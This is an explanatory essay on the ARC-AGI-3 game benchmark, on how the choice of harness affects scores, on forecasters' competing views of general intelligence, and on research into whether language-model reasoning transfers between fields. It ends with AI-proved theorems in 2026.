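| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup, or harness, is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each action (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*) and carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The other harness keeps the reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI gave the example of GPT-5.6 Sol, which, once it could keep its reasoning,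 solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had passed the first.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports for comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent in the more generous setup with Sol's 7.8 per cent in the standard one. The fair comparison for Sol's score is Astra's 62.7 per cent in the standard setup. TNW also points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the more generous setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard one.

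The standard setup treats all companies' models alike, which makes it fairer for comparing them, but the other seems closer for a comparison with people, because nobody made the human players forget why they had chosen their last move. The second setup also contains no advice about the games, unlike some harnesses that outside researchers have built. In one early trial, a harness designed around three of the games raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, supplied a very general method, in which models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program against what happened, and planned with it. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 then reached 99 per cent on the public games.

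When its reasoning was kept, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model works out how a game operates, it usually uses about as many actions as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer even after machines could finish the games. Astra cost far more than the human testers, at around $340 a game. The testers earned about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

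Cheaper systems have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the foundation's competition that was built on a freely available model and scored 75.56 in nine hours on a single graphics processor. Its agents wrote down the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out, and the model itself was not trained on the test games. This fits the Stanford experiment, in which models handled new material much better when it was in the prompt than after further training on it. A model that can keep a record of what it has tried can learn from a few dozen moves.

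### What the models brought with them

Dubey and colleagues' question applies to machines too. Claude Opus 5 was the first leading model that a company developed after the format of the ARC-AGI-3 games became public, so its training may have included similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a check by Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 also improved on its predecessor in these games, but by much less. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same type. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a single bad game may be a fluke, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while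 trailing far behind overall.

Earlier versions of the test had a clearer problem, because a model could recognise them. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, given a puzzle as bare numbers and not told which test it was taking, referred to the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. The games are harder to recognise because the private ones deliberately differ from the 25 public ones.

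Even a model that had never seen a similar game would bring a lot of relevant knowledge to it. Astra recorded positions and plans in a compact algebraic notation it devised. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver and then extended it to predict the movements of guards. The designers kept mathematics and programming out of the games, but Astra could still use its knowledge of both. People have a smaller advantage of the same kind, since an adult tester may have played hundreds of video games. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that a machine can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do, but weaker evidence about reasoning apart from knowledge.

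### How good were the people?

The foundation describes the games as 100 per cent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each one, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. In one game only 2 of 12 players finished. Typical testers would therefore have scored well below 100 per cent, though far above the 0.5 per cent that the best model managed in March.

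The human number for each level is the median among players who completed it, which excludes everyone who got stuck. When Astra beat that median, it did better than the typical successful player. ARC Prize also dropped or revised games that people found too hard but kept those that only machines failed, which favours humans. Both choices made the gap in March look larger than it would have against average people, and they make the results since September more impressive.

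ARC Prize made the standard easier in another respect. It originally compared models with the second-best player on each level, but switched to the median player because one lucky run could set the standard. The scoring changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, so they explain almost none of the later rise.

The testers were members of the public in San Francisco. They had 90 minutes for about nine games, with one attempt at each and no pen or paper. Scientists with a week might do much better, but the benchmark was meant to measure what people can do when they first see a game.

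### Closed games

ARC-AGI-3 gives players few examples, but its games give very good feedback. The same action in the same position always has the same effect, every effect appears immediately, and the game shows when a level is complete. A player with a theory about the rules can test it with the next move. AlphaZero also made its own data in a world with fixed rules, but it needed millions of games, while Astra needed a few dozen moves.

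The results weaken one of the two conditions that *ARC-AGI-3* set for reasoning models, that a model must already know a field well, because nobody could have given Astra the rules of the private games. They do not test the other condition, that a model needs an exact check on its answers, because the games supply one. By contrast, someone negotiating with an armed movement may get a single attempt, wait months for the outcome, and never learn whether another offer would have worked.

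ARC Prize declined to call Astra's result proof of general intelligence, citing the games' fixed mechanics and closed goals. Its next test, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, will set tasks that require new ideas. The designers will have to decide how to score an idea that nobody has had before, and they cannot use the median of ten people in a testing centre as the standard.

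## 2008 to 2026: the dispute among AI forecasters

Forecasters mostly agree on what models score on tests such as ARC-AGI-3 but disagree about what the scores mean for harder work, largely because they explain human ability in different ways. Much of the argument has taken place on blogs and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias.

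### A core that works on any subject

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design could go from modest ability to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours. He relied heavily on a comparison between people and chimpanzees. According to the wiki entry *general intelligence*, people share 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, but can learn a far wider range of subjects. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb inside it. If this capacity came from modest changes to an ape's brain, a program might also gain it through modest changes.

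This capacity is distinct from Spearman's *g*, which describes differences among people. *General intelligence* explains the distinction by analogy with flight. Someone building the first aeroplane needs to know how birds stay up, not why some pigeons fly faster than others. Much of the evidence against far transfer therefore does little to undermine the view. Both groups in a training study already have whatever separates people from chimpanzees, so a failure to add to it is weak evidence about where it came from. The finding that toddlers solved physical problems no better than chimpanzees is harder to reconcile with the view, though a human advantage in reasoning might appear later in childhood.

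Some alignment researchers treat general intelligence as all or nothing. They compare it with Turing completeness, a machine's ability to carry out any calculation given enough time and memory. A machine either has this ability or lacks it, and some very simple machines have it. These researchers argue that people can form a concept of anything by grouping its details, as when they think of a mass of traders as a market. A program that could invent such concepts and plan with them would, they argue, suddenly become capable in every domain, while any lesser program would fail at truly new problems.

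Critics reply that ordinary computers have been Turing-complete for decades, and that programmers have combined them with planning methods since the General Problem Solver without any such jump. Defenders answer that the program must plan with concepts it has invented itself. But people can plan with concepts they invented, and most still need years of study to become physicists. Even if the threshold exists, most of the work seems to remain after a program crosses it.

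*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers evidence from machines. Deep Blue could play only chess, while a variant of the method behind AlphaGo also set records at chess and did well at Atari video games. The supplement concedes that nobody has a mature theory of what makes a method general. Each network also had to train on its own game, so the comparison is weak evidence that reasoning, once a system has it, carries over to new tasks.

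Yudkowsky also used to draw a chart on which the least intelligent person and Einstein stood almost side by side, which implied that AI would pass quickly from one to the other. In 2025 he accepted that he had underestimated the distance, though he added that AI had covered it in about five years, less than 7 per cent of the field's 75-year history. His forecast about mathematics was better. In 2021 he gave AI at least a 16 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, gave it 8 per cent. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. This is only mild evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, because it is a single event to which he gave about twice the probability that Christiano did.

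Some defenders of the chart say that language models reached ordinary human level fast because they imitate ordinary human writing, then slowed because records of the best thinking are rare. In their view, the models never had the general core, so their pace is no evidence of how fast a system with that core would improve. That may be true, but it makes the view hard to test. Astra learned games that nobody had shown it, so either it has the core and its other abilities should have jumped suddenly too, or a machine can handle quite a lot of novelty without the core.

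### Content and practice

Hanson drew a different lesson from the history of AI. In a 2008 post praising Cyc, he endorsed Lenat's view that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He expected AI ability to come from many separate pieces of knowledge and many small improvements, spread across the economy, so that no single project would get far ahead of the others.

A later exchange on LessWrong summarized the disagreement as whether general intelligence is a general learning algorithm plus data, or a learning algorithm plus general data. People who hold the first view see the moon landing as a savannah ape solving a problem far outside its experience. People who hold the second point out that the United States put Wernher von Braun, who had already built rockets for Nazi Germany, in charge of building the rocket. They also cite the failure of far transfer, and children's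 habit of copying others more faithfully than apes do.

A user called tangerine, in *All of tangerine's Comments + Replies*, holds the second view and calls general intelligence a myth. Tangerine's evidence includes the case of Genie, a girl in California who grew up in near-total isolation until she was 13 and never became a fully independent adult. But her father also abused her severely, so her case cannot show the effect of a lack of teaching alone.

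Others on the forum accept that people learn from culture but think Henrich exaggerates. One critic complained that Henrich makes Inuit seal hunting sound harder to work out than it was, for instance by including a soapstone lamp for cooking the meat when Inuit ate it raw. That example is weak, because Inuit ate seal both raw and cooked. A better objection is that stranded sailors only needed to kill seals, not copy the Inuit method exactly, and they had metal and wood from their ships. Another critic argued that the modern human body came long before the cultural advances that mattered most, so biology must have led. tangerine replied that tools and bodies shaped each other, which fits the fact that stone tools are more than two million years old.

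Reed applies the same idea to machines. He points out that AI could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to work as a lawyer, which suggests that it gets good at whatever it has practised. According to a company that builds training tasks, an engineer may spend a week building a task to fix one observed failure. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to program as well as they do would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work. He thinks most other jobs are in that position today.

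The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that some information exists only because people act in markets. Reed concludes from this that nobody can simulate what customers want before they have chosen. He therefore expects AI to gain broad ability slowly, through use in the economy, even if AI fully automates AI research.

Forethought disagrees, arguing that automated researchers could invent a learning algorithm that no longer needs millions of examples per task. Reed answers that these researchers could not tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought has the better case for closed tasks, which have fixed rules and a clear result, because developers can build thousands of new games, but Reed's objection holds for negotiation and strategy.

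The available data also limit what better learning can achieve, whatever the algorithm. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* objects that any set of data supports only so much inference, however long the reasoner thinks. A curve of constant acceleration passes through any three positions, so three frames cannot even test whether the apple's acceleration was constant. More frames could, but gravity weakens by only about one part in a million over a three-metre drop, which is too little for an ordinary camera to detect. General relativity could still be one hypothesis among others, which is all Yudkowsky claimed, but choosing between them would take other data.

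### Two students

Sutskever holds a third view, that people have a better way of learning and machines need new methods to match it. In the conversation with Patel, he described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said models are like a more extreme version of the first. Companies collect every competition problem they can find, generate more, and train models on all of them. He suspected that they also choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to score well on. Such training would explain why the models of 2025 did well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, might introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

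The analogy is flawed as evidence about practice because a student who does very well after a hundredth of the practice is probably more able to begin with, and greater ability alone would predict a better career. Thorndike's Latin pupils presented the same problem. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever said that the student simply had "it".

Sutskever also offered the value function as a mechanism. In reinforcement learning, it estimates how well things are going before the final result arrives, just as a chess player who loses a piece can tell the game is going badly. He thinks people have a very robust value function, made partly of emotions. He recalled a patient who lost all emotion through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose socks. He said a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours because they can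 immediately sense how badly they are driving.

This inner sense, the human value function, seems to work best where feedback or evolution has trained it, and neither has trained it for long-range strategy. A driver sees the car drift as soon as it happens, but Kahneman's confidence in his assessments of officer candidates was no guide to their accuracy. If the sense were reliable everywhere, it would give people a large advantage in fields without feedback.

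Forecasters on Sutskever's side often point out that a person improves far more from a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does. Their opponents reply that almost nobody has tried to make game programs learn from few games, because a program can so easily play more games against itself. The programs' networks are also small, and larger networks tend to learn more from each example. By one rough estimate, the game networks are about 100 times smaller than language models, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than a brain.

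That reply has some support. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero to learn quickly, and it slightly exceeded the usual human benchmark on the median of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. But people bring to a new game knowledge that such a program lacks, as Dubey's redrawn game showed, so neither comparison isolates the ability to learn.

### Is human generality an illusion?

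The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects the comparison with a general human mind. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said on a podcast in December 2025 that people seem general only to themselves. One of his examples was chess, which he said people play badly because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. He also thinks language models alone will not reach human-level ability, because the real world is too complicated to turn into tokens.

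Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would have to do well at every possible task. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains and AI models approximate Turing machines, so they can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

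LeCun and his co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They claim that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since even an easily written program can beat him. They reply to Hassabis that real minds have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

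For example, a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 40 yes-or-no facts covers about 1.1 trillion combinations. If the answers follow no pattern, the only way to know the rule is to store them all, which nobody could do. But hardly anyone needs to, because the problems people care about usually have patterns. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite a theorem that no learning algorithm is best on every problem. Its relevance is limited for the same reason, since it averages over all possible problems, most of which are patternless.

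The two sides therefore disagree less about what people can do than about what to compare human abilities with. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of general intelligence with the speed of learning new tasks, including useful ones that people cannot do. Chess is a poor example for them by that measure, because a grandmaster learns from far fewer games than AlphaZero did.

Hassabis's defence doesn't help forecasters much either. "Given enough data" is the very condition that fails in a field with little data.

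### Trading ability for knowledge

Others on LessWrong take the middle view that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a lot of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They see language models as mediocre learners that match people in many fields because they have absorbed so much, including many procedures for solving problems.

In an invented formula that illustrates this, skill equals learning ability times the base-10 logarithm of the number of examples seen. A person with ability 10 who has seen 1,000 examples has a skill of 30. A machine with ability 3 needs ten billion examples to match that, and if only a million exist, its skill cannot exceed 18. Doubling the machine's ability to 6 cuts the number it needs from ten billion to 100,000, so a modest improvement in learning ability can replace a huge amount of data.

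In the baseball experiment, knowledge more than made up for poor reading. This gives some support to the idea that knowledge can substitute for intelligence, but the rate of substitution must differ between tasks. Another objection is that intelligence may itself be knowledge of how to solve problems. In that case, the substitution is between knowledge useful in many fields, such as the rules of statistics, and knowledge useful in one.

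### What each position predicts

The three kinds of task are verifiable tasks, closed tasks that are new to the machine, and judgement without feedback. Few of these people made forecasts for all three, so parts of the table are inferred from their arguments.

ARC-AGI-3 has already tested the predictions in the middle column. Astra's results count against the prediction that people would keep learning such games faster than AI models, unless the way the model was trained or the way its reasoning was kept counts as the new method Sutskever wanted. The results fit the content view only if practice on similar games or general knowledge explains them. The positions differ most in the last column, where evidence is hardest to get because few results show who was right.

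| Position | Verifiable tasks | New but closed tasks | Judgement without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| General core (Yudkowsky) | Machines far ahead once they have the core | Sudden success at nearly all of them | Machines far ahead too, because the same reasoning applies |
| Content and practice (Hanson, Reed) | Machines ahead wherever they can practise | Success depends on overlap with earlier practice | Machines and people both weak until someone gathers real results |
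| People learn better (Sutskever) | High test scores, weaker related work | People learn faster until new methods arrive | People ahead until then |
| Generality is an illusion (LeCun, Goldfeder and colleagues) | Specialised machines far ahead | No special human advantage outside tasks that evolution favoured | People weaker than they believe, and machines need better models of the world |
| Ability traded for knowledge | Machines ahead through sheer knowledge | People ahead while they learn faster | People ahead, but with low skill on both sides |

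## 2020 to 2026: what language models carry from one field to another

Forecasters disagree about whether reasoning learned in one field helps in another. Experiments on people rarely settle the question, because people choose what they study. Researchers can avoid this problem with language models by training copies of the same network on different subjects and giving them all the same tests, because the copies start with the same ability. They can also give models the reasoning problems that psychologists designed for people.

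### Familiar problems with a changed detail

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same logic problems to people and to models of the GPT-3.5 generation, which are now outdated. Both were more likely to accept a faulty argument when its conclusion was believable. Most of the models, like people, also did better on Wason's card task when the rule was realistic.

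*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed one assumption in each of eleven tasks that models did well. One altered task used addition in base 9, where 27 plus 62 is 100 rather than 89, and another used chess with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the originals, so it seemed to have some general procedures alongside many narrow ones.

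Familiar content influences newer models less, at least in logic. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh's *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on arguments such as "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore cars have engines", whose conclusion is true but does not follow. Scores on arguments where logic and common sense agree differed from scores on arguments where they conflict by under 2 points in the best models and by as much as 46.9 points in weaker ones.

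Stronger models still often got altered riddles wrong. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed a few words in thirty well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the solver only has to count the days. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 85 per cent of the real riddles right and 51 per cent of the altered ones. A hundred people tested at Princeton got 51 per cent of the real riddles right and 81 per cent of the altered ones. The better the models could recite a riddle from its opening words, the worse they did on its altered version. Chess players make a similar mistake when a familiar solution keeps them from seeing a better one.

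The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had to answer without first working through the problem. Ending a question by asking how something is possible also prompts the solver to look for a trick.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The average score was 96 per cent on textbook probability exercises and 59 per cent on twenty counterintuitive problems, where ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best with 84 per cent. When the researchers disguised famous paradoxes, performance fell by more than 20 per cent on average, and models without step-by-step reasoning did worst.

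One of their problems reverses the Monty Hall game. In the original, a player picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the car is opens another door to reveal a sheep. Switching doors then doubles the player's chance of winning the car. In the altered game, the player wants a "golden" sheep, which the host cannot tell from the ordinary one, and the host reveals the ordinary sheep. The host was certain to do this if the player's door hides the golden sheep, but had only an even chance of doing so if it hides the car. The golden sheep is therefore twice as likely as the car to be behind the player's door, so the player should stay. Several models gave the standard answer, which is to switch.

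Small models also rely on knowledge from training when a document contradicts it. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), researchers changed the facts in a database and asked the same questions. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.4-Mini's score fell from 77 to 58 per cent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's from 95 to 89.

None of these tests included the models of autumn 2026, which did far better than their predecessors on ARC-AGI-3, so the size of the drops may already be out of date. People also have trouble with unfamiliar content, so the drops separate models from people less sharply than critics suggest.

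### Measuring knowledge and reasoning separately

In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) tried to divide a model's score into knowledge and reasoning. They gave 15 models multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each model had to answer immediately, and then in a separate mode could reason step by step and revise its answer. The researchers counted the score from the immediate answers as knowledge and the change in score after revision as reasoning.

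| Model | Right at once | Share of wrong answers that thinking corrected | Share of right answers that thinking spoiled | Right after thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9% | 29.9% | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8% | 36.5% | 11.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | 33.9% | 6.8% | 81.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 77.7% | 54.6% | 5.5% | 85.6% |

Out of 100 questions, the smallest Qwen model got 54 right without thinking first. Thinking corrected 14 of its wrong answers but made 18 of its right answers wrong, so its score fell to 50. Larger Qwen models had much more knowledge and lost fewer right answers by thinking, but they corrected about the same share of their mistakes.

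QwQ is the same size as Qwen 32B, but its developers trained it to reason at length. Its quick answers were no better than Qwen's, yet it corrected 55 per cent of its mistakes, compared with 34 per cent for Qwen. Training can therefore improve reasoning while leaving knowledge almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the two are distinct in a model.

On average, thinking raised scores by 19 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 0.5 in biology and medicine, and lowered them by 3 in political science. Yang and colleagues infer that reasoning cannot make up for missing facts. But QwQ gained 10.5 points in law and 19.7 in philosophy, where the average model gained almost nothing, so the gain from thinking in a subject depends partly on how well the model reasons.

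The method is crude, because a model that answers at once still computes something, and one that thinks at length can recall more facts as it does so. Yang and colleagues also placed knowledge in a network's lower layers, which process the input first, and reasoning in its higher ones. But *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* found no reliable difference between tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning on one measure of activity in the lowest layers. Adding the same closing word to every question reshuffled the results.

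The same work did find a difference just before a model begins its answer. A simple classifier, trained to predict the correct option from the model's internal activity at that point, often succeeded on factual science questions. On logic and mathematics questions, it usually did little better than always guessing the most common answer. This fits the idea that a model recalls a fact directly but has to work out an inference in steps. Recall and inference still interfere with each other. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues, who traced the parts of a network that handle syllogisms and found that they work on any content but are entangled with the model's knowledge of the world.

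If reasoning and knowledge are distinct, a developer might be able to keep a model's reasoning and discard most of its knowledge. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed such a model in 2025 and called it a "cognitive core". It would have a few billion parameters, perhaps eventually one billion, and would store few facts and look up the rest as needed. He thought current models depend too heavily on what they have memorised.

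The Qwen results test Karpathy's idea only indirectly. In its favour, larger models mostly gained knowledge, and the smallest model corrected nearly as large a share of its mistakes as one twenty times its size. But its reasoning also turned a third of its right answers into wrong ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models do this less because they bring fewer false facts into their reasoning. A core that looks things up would still need enough knowledge to notice when a step is wrong.

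### Training on one subject, testing on another

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that Thorndike could not. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, each on 5,000 problems from one subject. The table gives the change in score on each test, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
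| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The untrained model's low scores cast doubt on the apparent finding that training on any subject helps with mathematics. It got about 40 per cent on the mathematics test, whereas *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.6 per cent for the same untrained model on the same test. On the four-option science questions, where guessing would give 25 per cent, it began at about 10 per cent and reached only 20 per cent after mathematics training. The untrained model was probably failing to finish its working or to state an answer in the required form, and training on any subject can correct that.

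The logic results are harder to explain away. In these puzzles, the solver must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. Logic training raised the model's score from 21 to 98 per cent, while mathematics training raised it to only 30. Practice at one kind of exact reasoning gave the model little help with another, whereas a person good at mathematics would expect to do well at these puzzles.

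*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compared two seven-billion-parameter models with the same design. One had already been trained on worked solutions, mainly in mathematics and programming, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Both were then trained on medical examples and given five medical tests. The reasoning-trained model averaged 38 per cent and the plain model 53. The reasoning-trained model's steps agreed with medical textbooks 56 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the plain model. Reinforcement learning on medical questions widened the gap in test scores, to 31 per cent for the reasoning-trained model and 60 for the plain one.

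So reasoning practice was associated with worse results. The cause may be the method of practice rather than the subject, because a model that learns by imitating worked solutions can lose other skills. To test this, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics by imitation and by reinforcement learning. The table shows the models' scores in per cent.

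| Test | Qwen3-14B, before | After imitating worked solutions | After reinforcement learning | Gemma-3-12B, before | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Health-care exams | 36.1 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
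| Tool use | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

Imitation nearly eliminated Qwen's ability to use software tools. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but its effects elsewhere differed between the two models even though they had trained on the same problems. The health-care scores barely changed, but they are little evidence about reasoning in medicine, because the researchers only checked which answer the model rated most likely and gave it no chance to reason.

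Cheng and colleagues explain the uneven results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In their simplified mathematical model, reinforcement learning makes strategies that succeeded in training more likely on other problems too, in proportion to how similar the network finds them:

new weight of a strategy = old chance × (growth in training)^similarity

Suppose a model uses algebra 20 per cent of the time and trial and error 80 per cent. Training on one problem makes algebra four times as likely there, at 80 per cent, and trial and error a quarter as likely, at 20 per cent. On a new problem with a similarity of 0.5, the multipliers are only 2 and 0.5, so the weights become 0.2 × 2 and 0.8 × 0.5. Both are 0.4, so the model uses each strategy half the time. This helps if the new problem needs algebra and does harm if it needs trial and error. The result is close to Thorndike's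 identical elements, except that training can also damage a skill that shares the wrong elements.

The evidence partly supports this account. After training, Qwen used an average of 2.7 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.2. Its success rate on a single attempt at a mathematics problem rose from 73 to 87 per cent. But given 1,024 attempts, it solved 97.8 per cent of the problems at least once before training and 96.6 per cent after. Much of the gain came from choosing well among solutions that the model could already produce. On a puzzle called BoxNet, however, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent, so training sometimes puts new problems within practical reach.

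What a model carries from one field to another depends on the variety of its training as well as the subject. Infinite Faculty's *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes an experiment by Raventós and Paul in which a network trained on a few versions of a task behaved as if it had memorised them, while one trained on enough versions could also handle new ones. Similarly, students who compared two stories were better at solving Duncker's tumour problem than students who read one. Companies train their models on far more kinds of task than these experiments used, so results from training on a single subject may understate what those models carry over.

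### From checkable answers to open questions

A forecast about judgement depends on a different kind of transfer, from problems with an answer key to requests without one. Yin and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts each. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems. A reward model, a second network that has learned from people's choices between answers which ones they prefer, scored whole replies to everyday chat requests.

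| Test | Untrained | Trained on mathematics | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Programming | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Chat requests (AlpacaEval) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Harder chat requests (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, even though it gave the model no correct answers. Transfer from mathematics to chat was weaker. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, still reached only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

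The result may owe much to the reward model. Yin and colleagues suggest that it had picked up some sense of correctness from people's preferences, so the chat-trained copy may also have been trained on a rough measure of correctness. In addition, another AI model judged the chat tests, and scoring well on everyday requests is quite different from choosing a good strategy in a field where people's preferences are a poor guide. In such a field, a reward model trained on those preferences would have learned people's mistakes.

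### A language from one book

When a model's training data contains very few examples of a language, the model has to learn it from the prompt. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested this on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. They gave models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, then scored translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their letter sequences matched those of a reference translation. The best model scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang and 44.7 when translating from it. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 57.0 and 51.6.

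In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in all the materials at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. Seth Aycock and colleagues then found that almost all of the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar, so the models were learning mainly from examples, not by reasoning from stated rules.

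Obscure programming languages test the opposite case, in which the rules are short but examples are rare. EsoLang-Bench, a benchmark from early 2026, contains simple problems to be solved in languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. Leading models solved most of the equivalent problems in Python but at best about a tenth in these languages. But the designers of some of these languages made them hard to use on purpose, so a skilled programmer with a manual might struggle too. The scores are also a weak guide to models released since.

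### New theorems and ordinary research

In autumn 2026 models also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. One of them, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate large determinants quickly, but the theorem implies that no method can calculate large permanents using only a modest number of additions and multiplications. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs on 23 November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

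Earlier that month a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations. Its system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

Nobody can recall a proof that does not yet exist, so these results rule out the idea that models only repeat what they have read. An OpenAI result from October is especially strong evidence because it gave a way to multiply very large numbers in slightly fewer steps than the known limit, which most experts had believed to be the best possible, as the mathematician David Harvey noted. The model reached a conclusion that most of the relevant text would have contradicted, whereas models got the altered riddles wrong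 by following familiar text.

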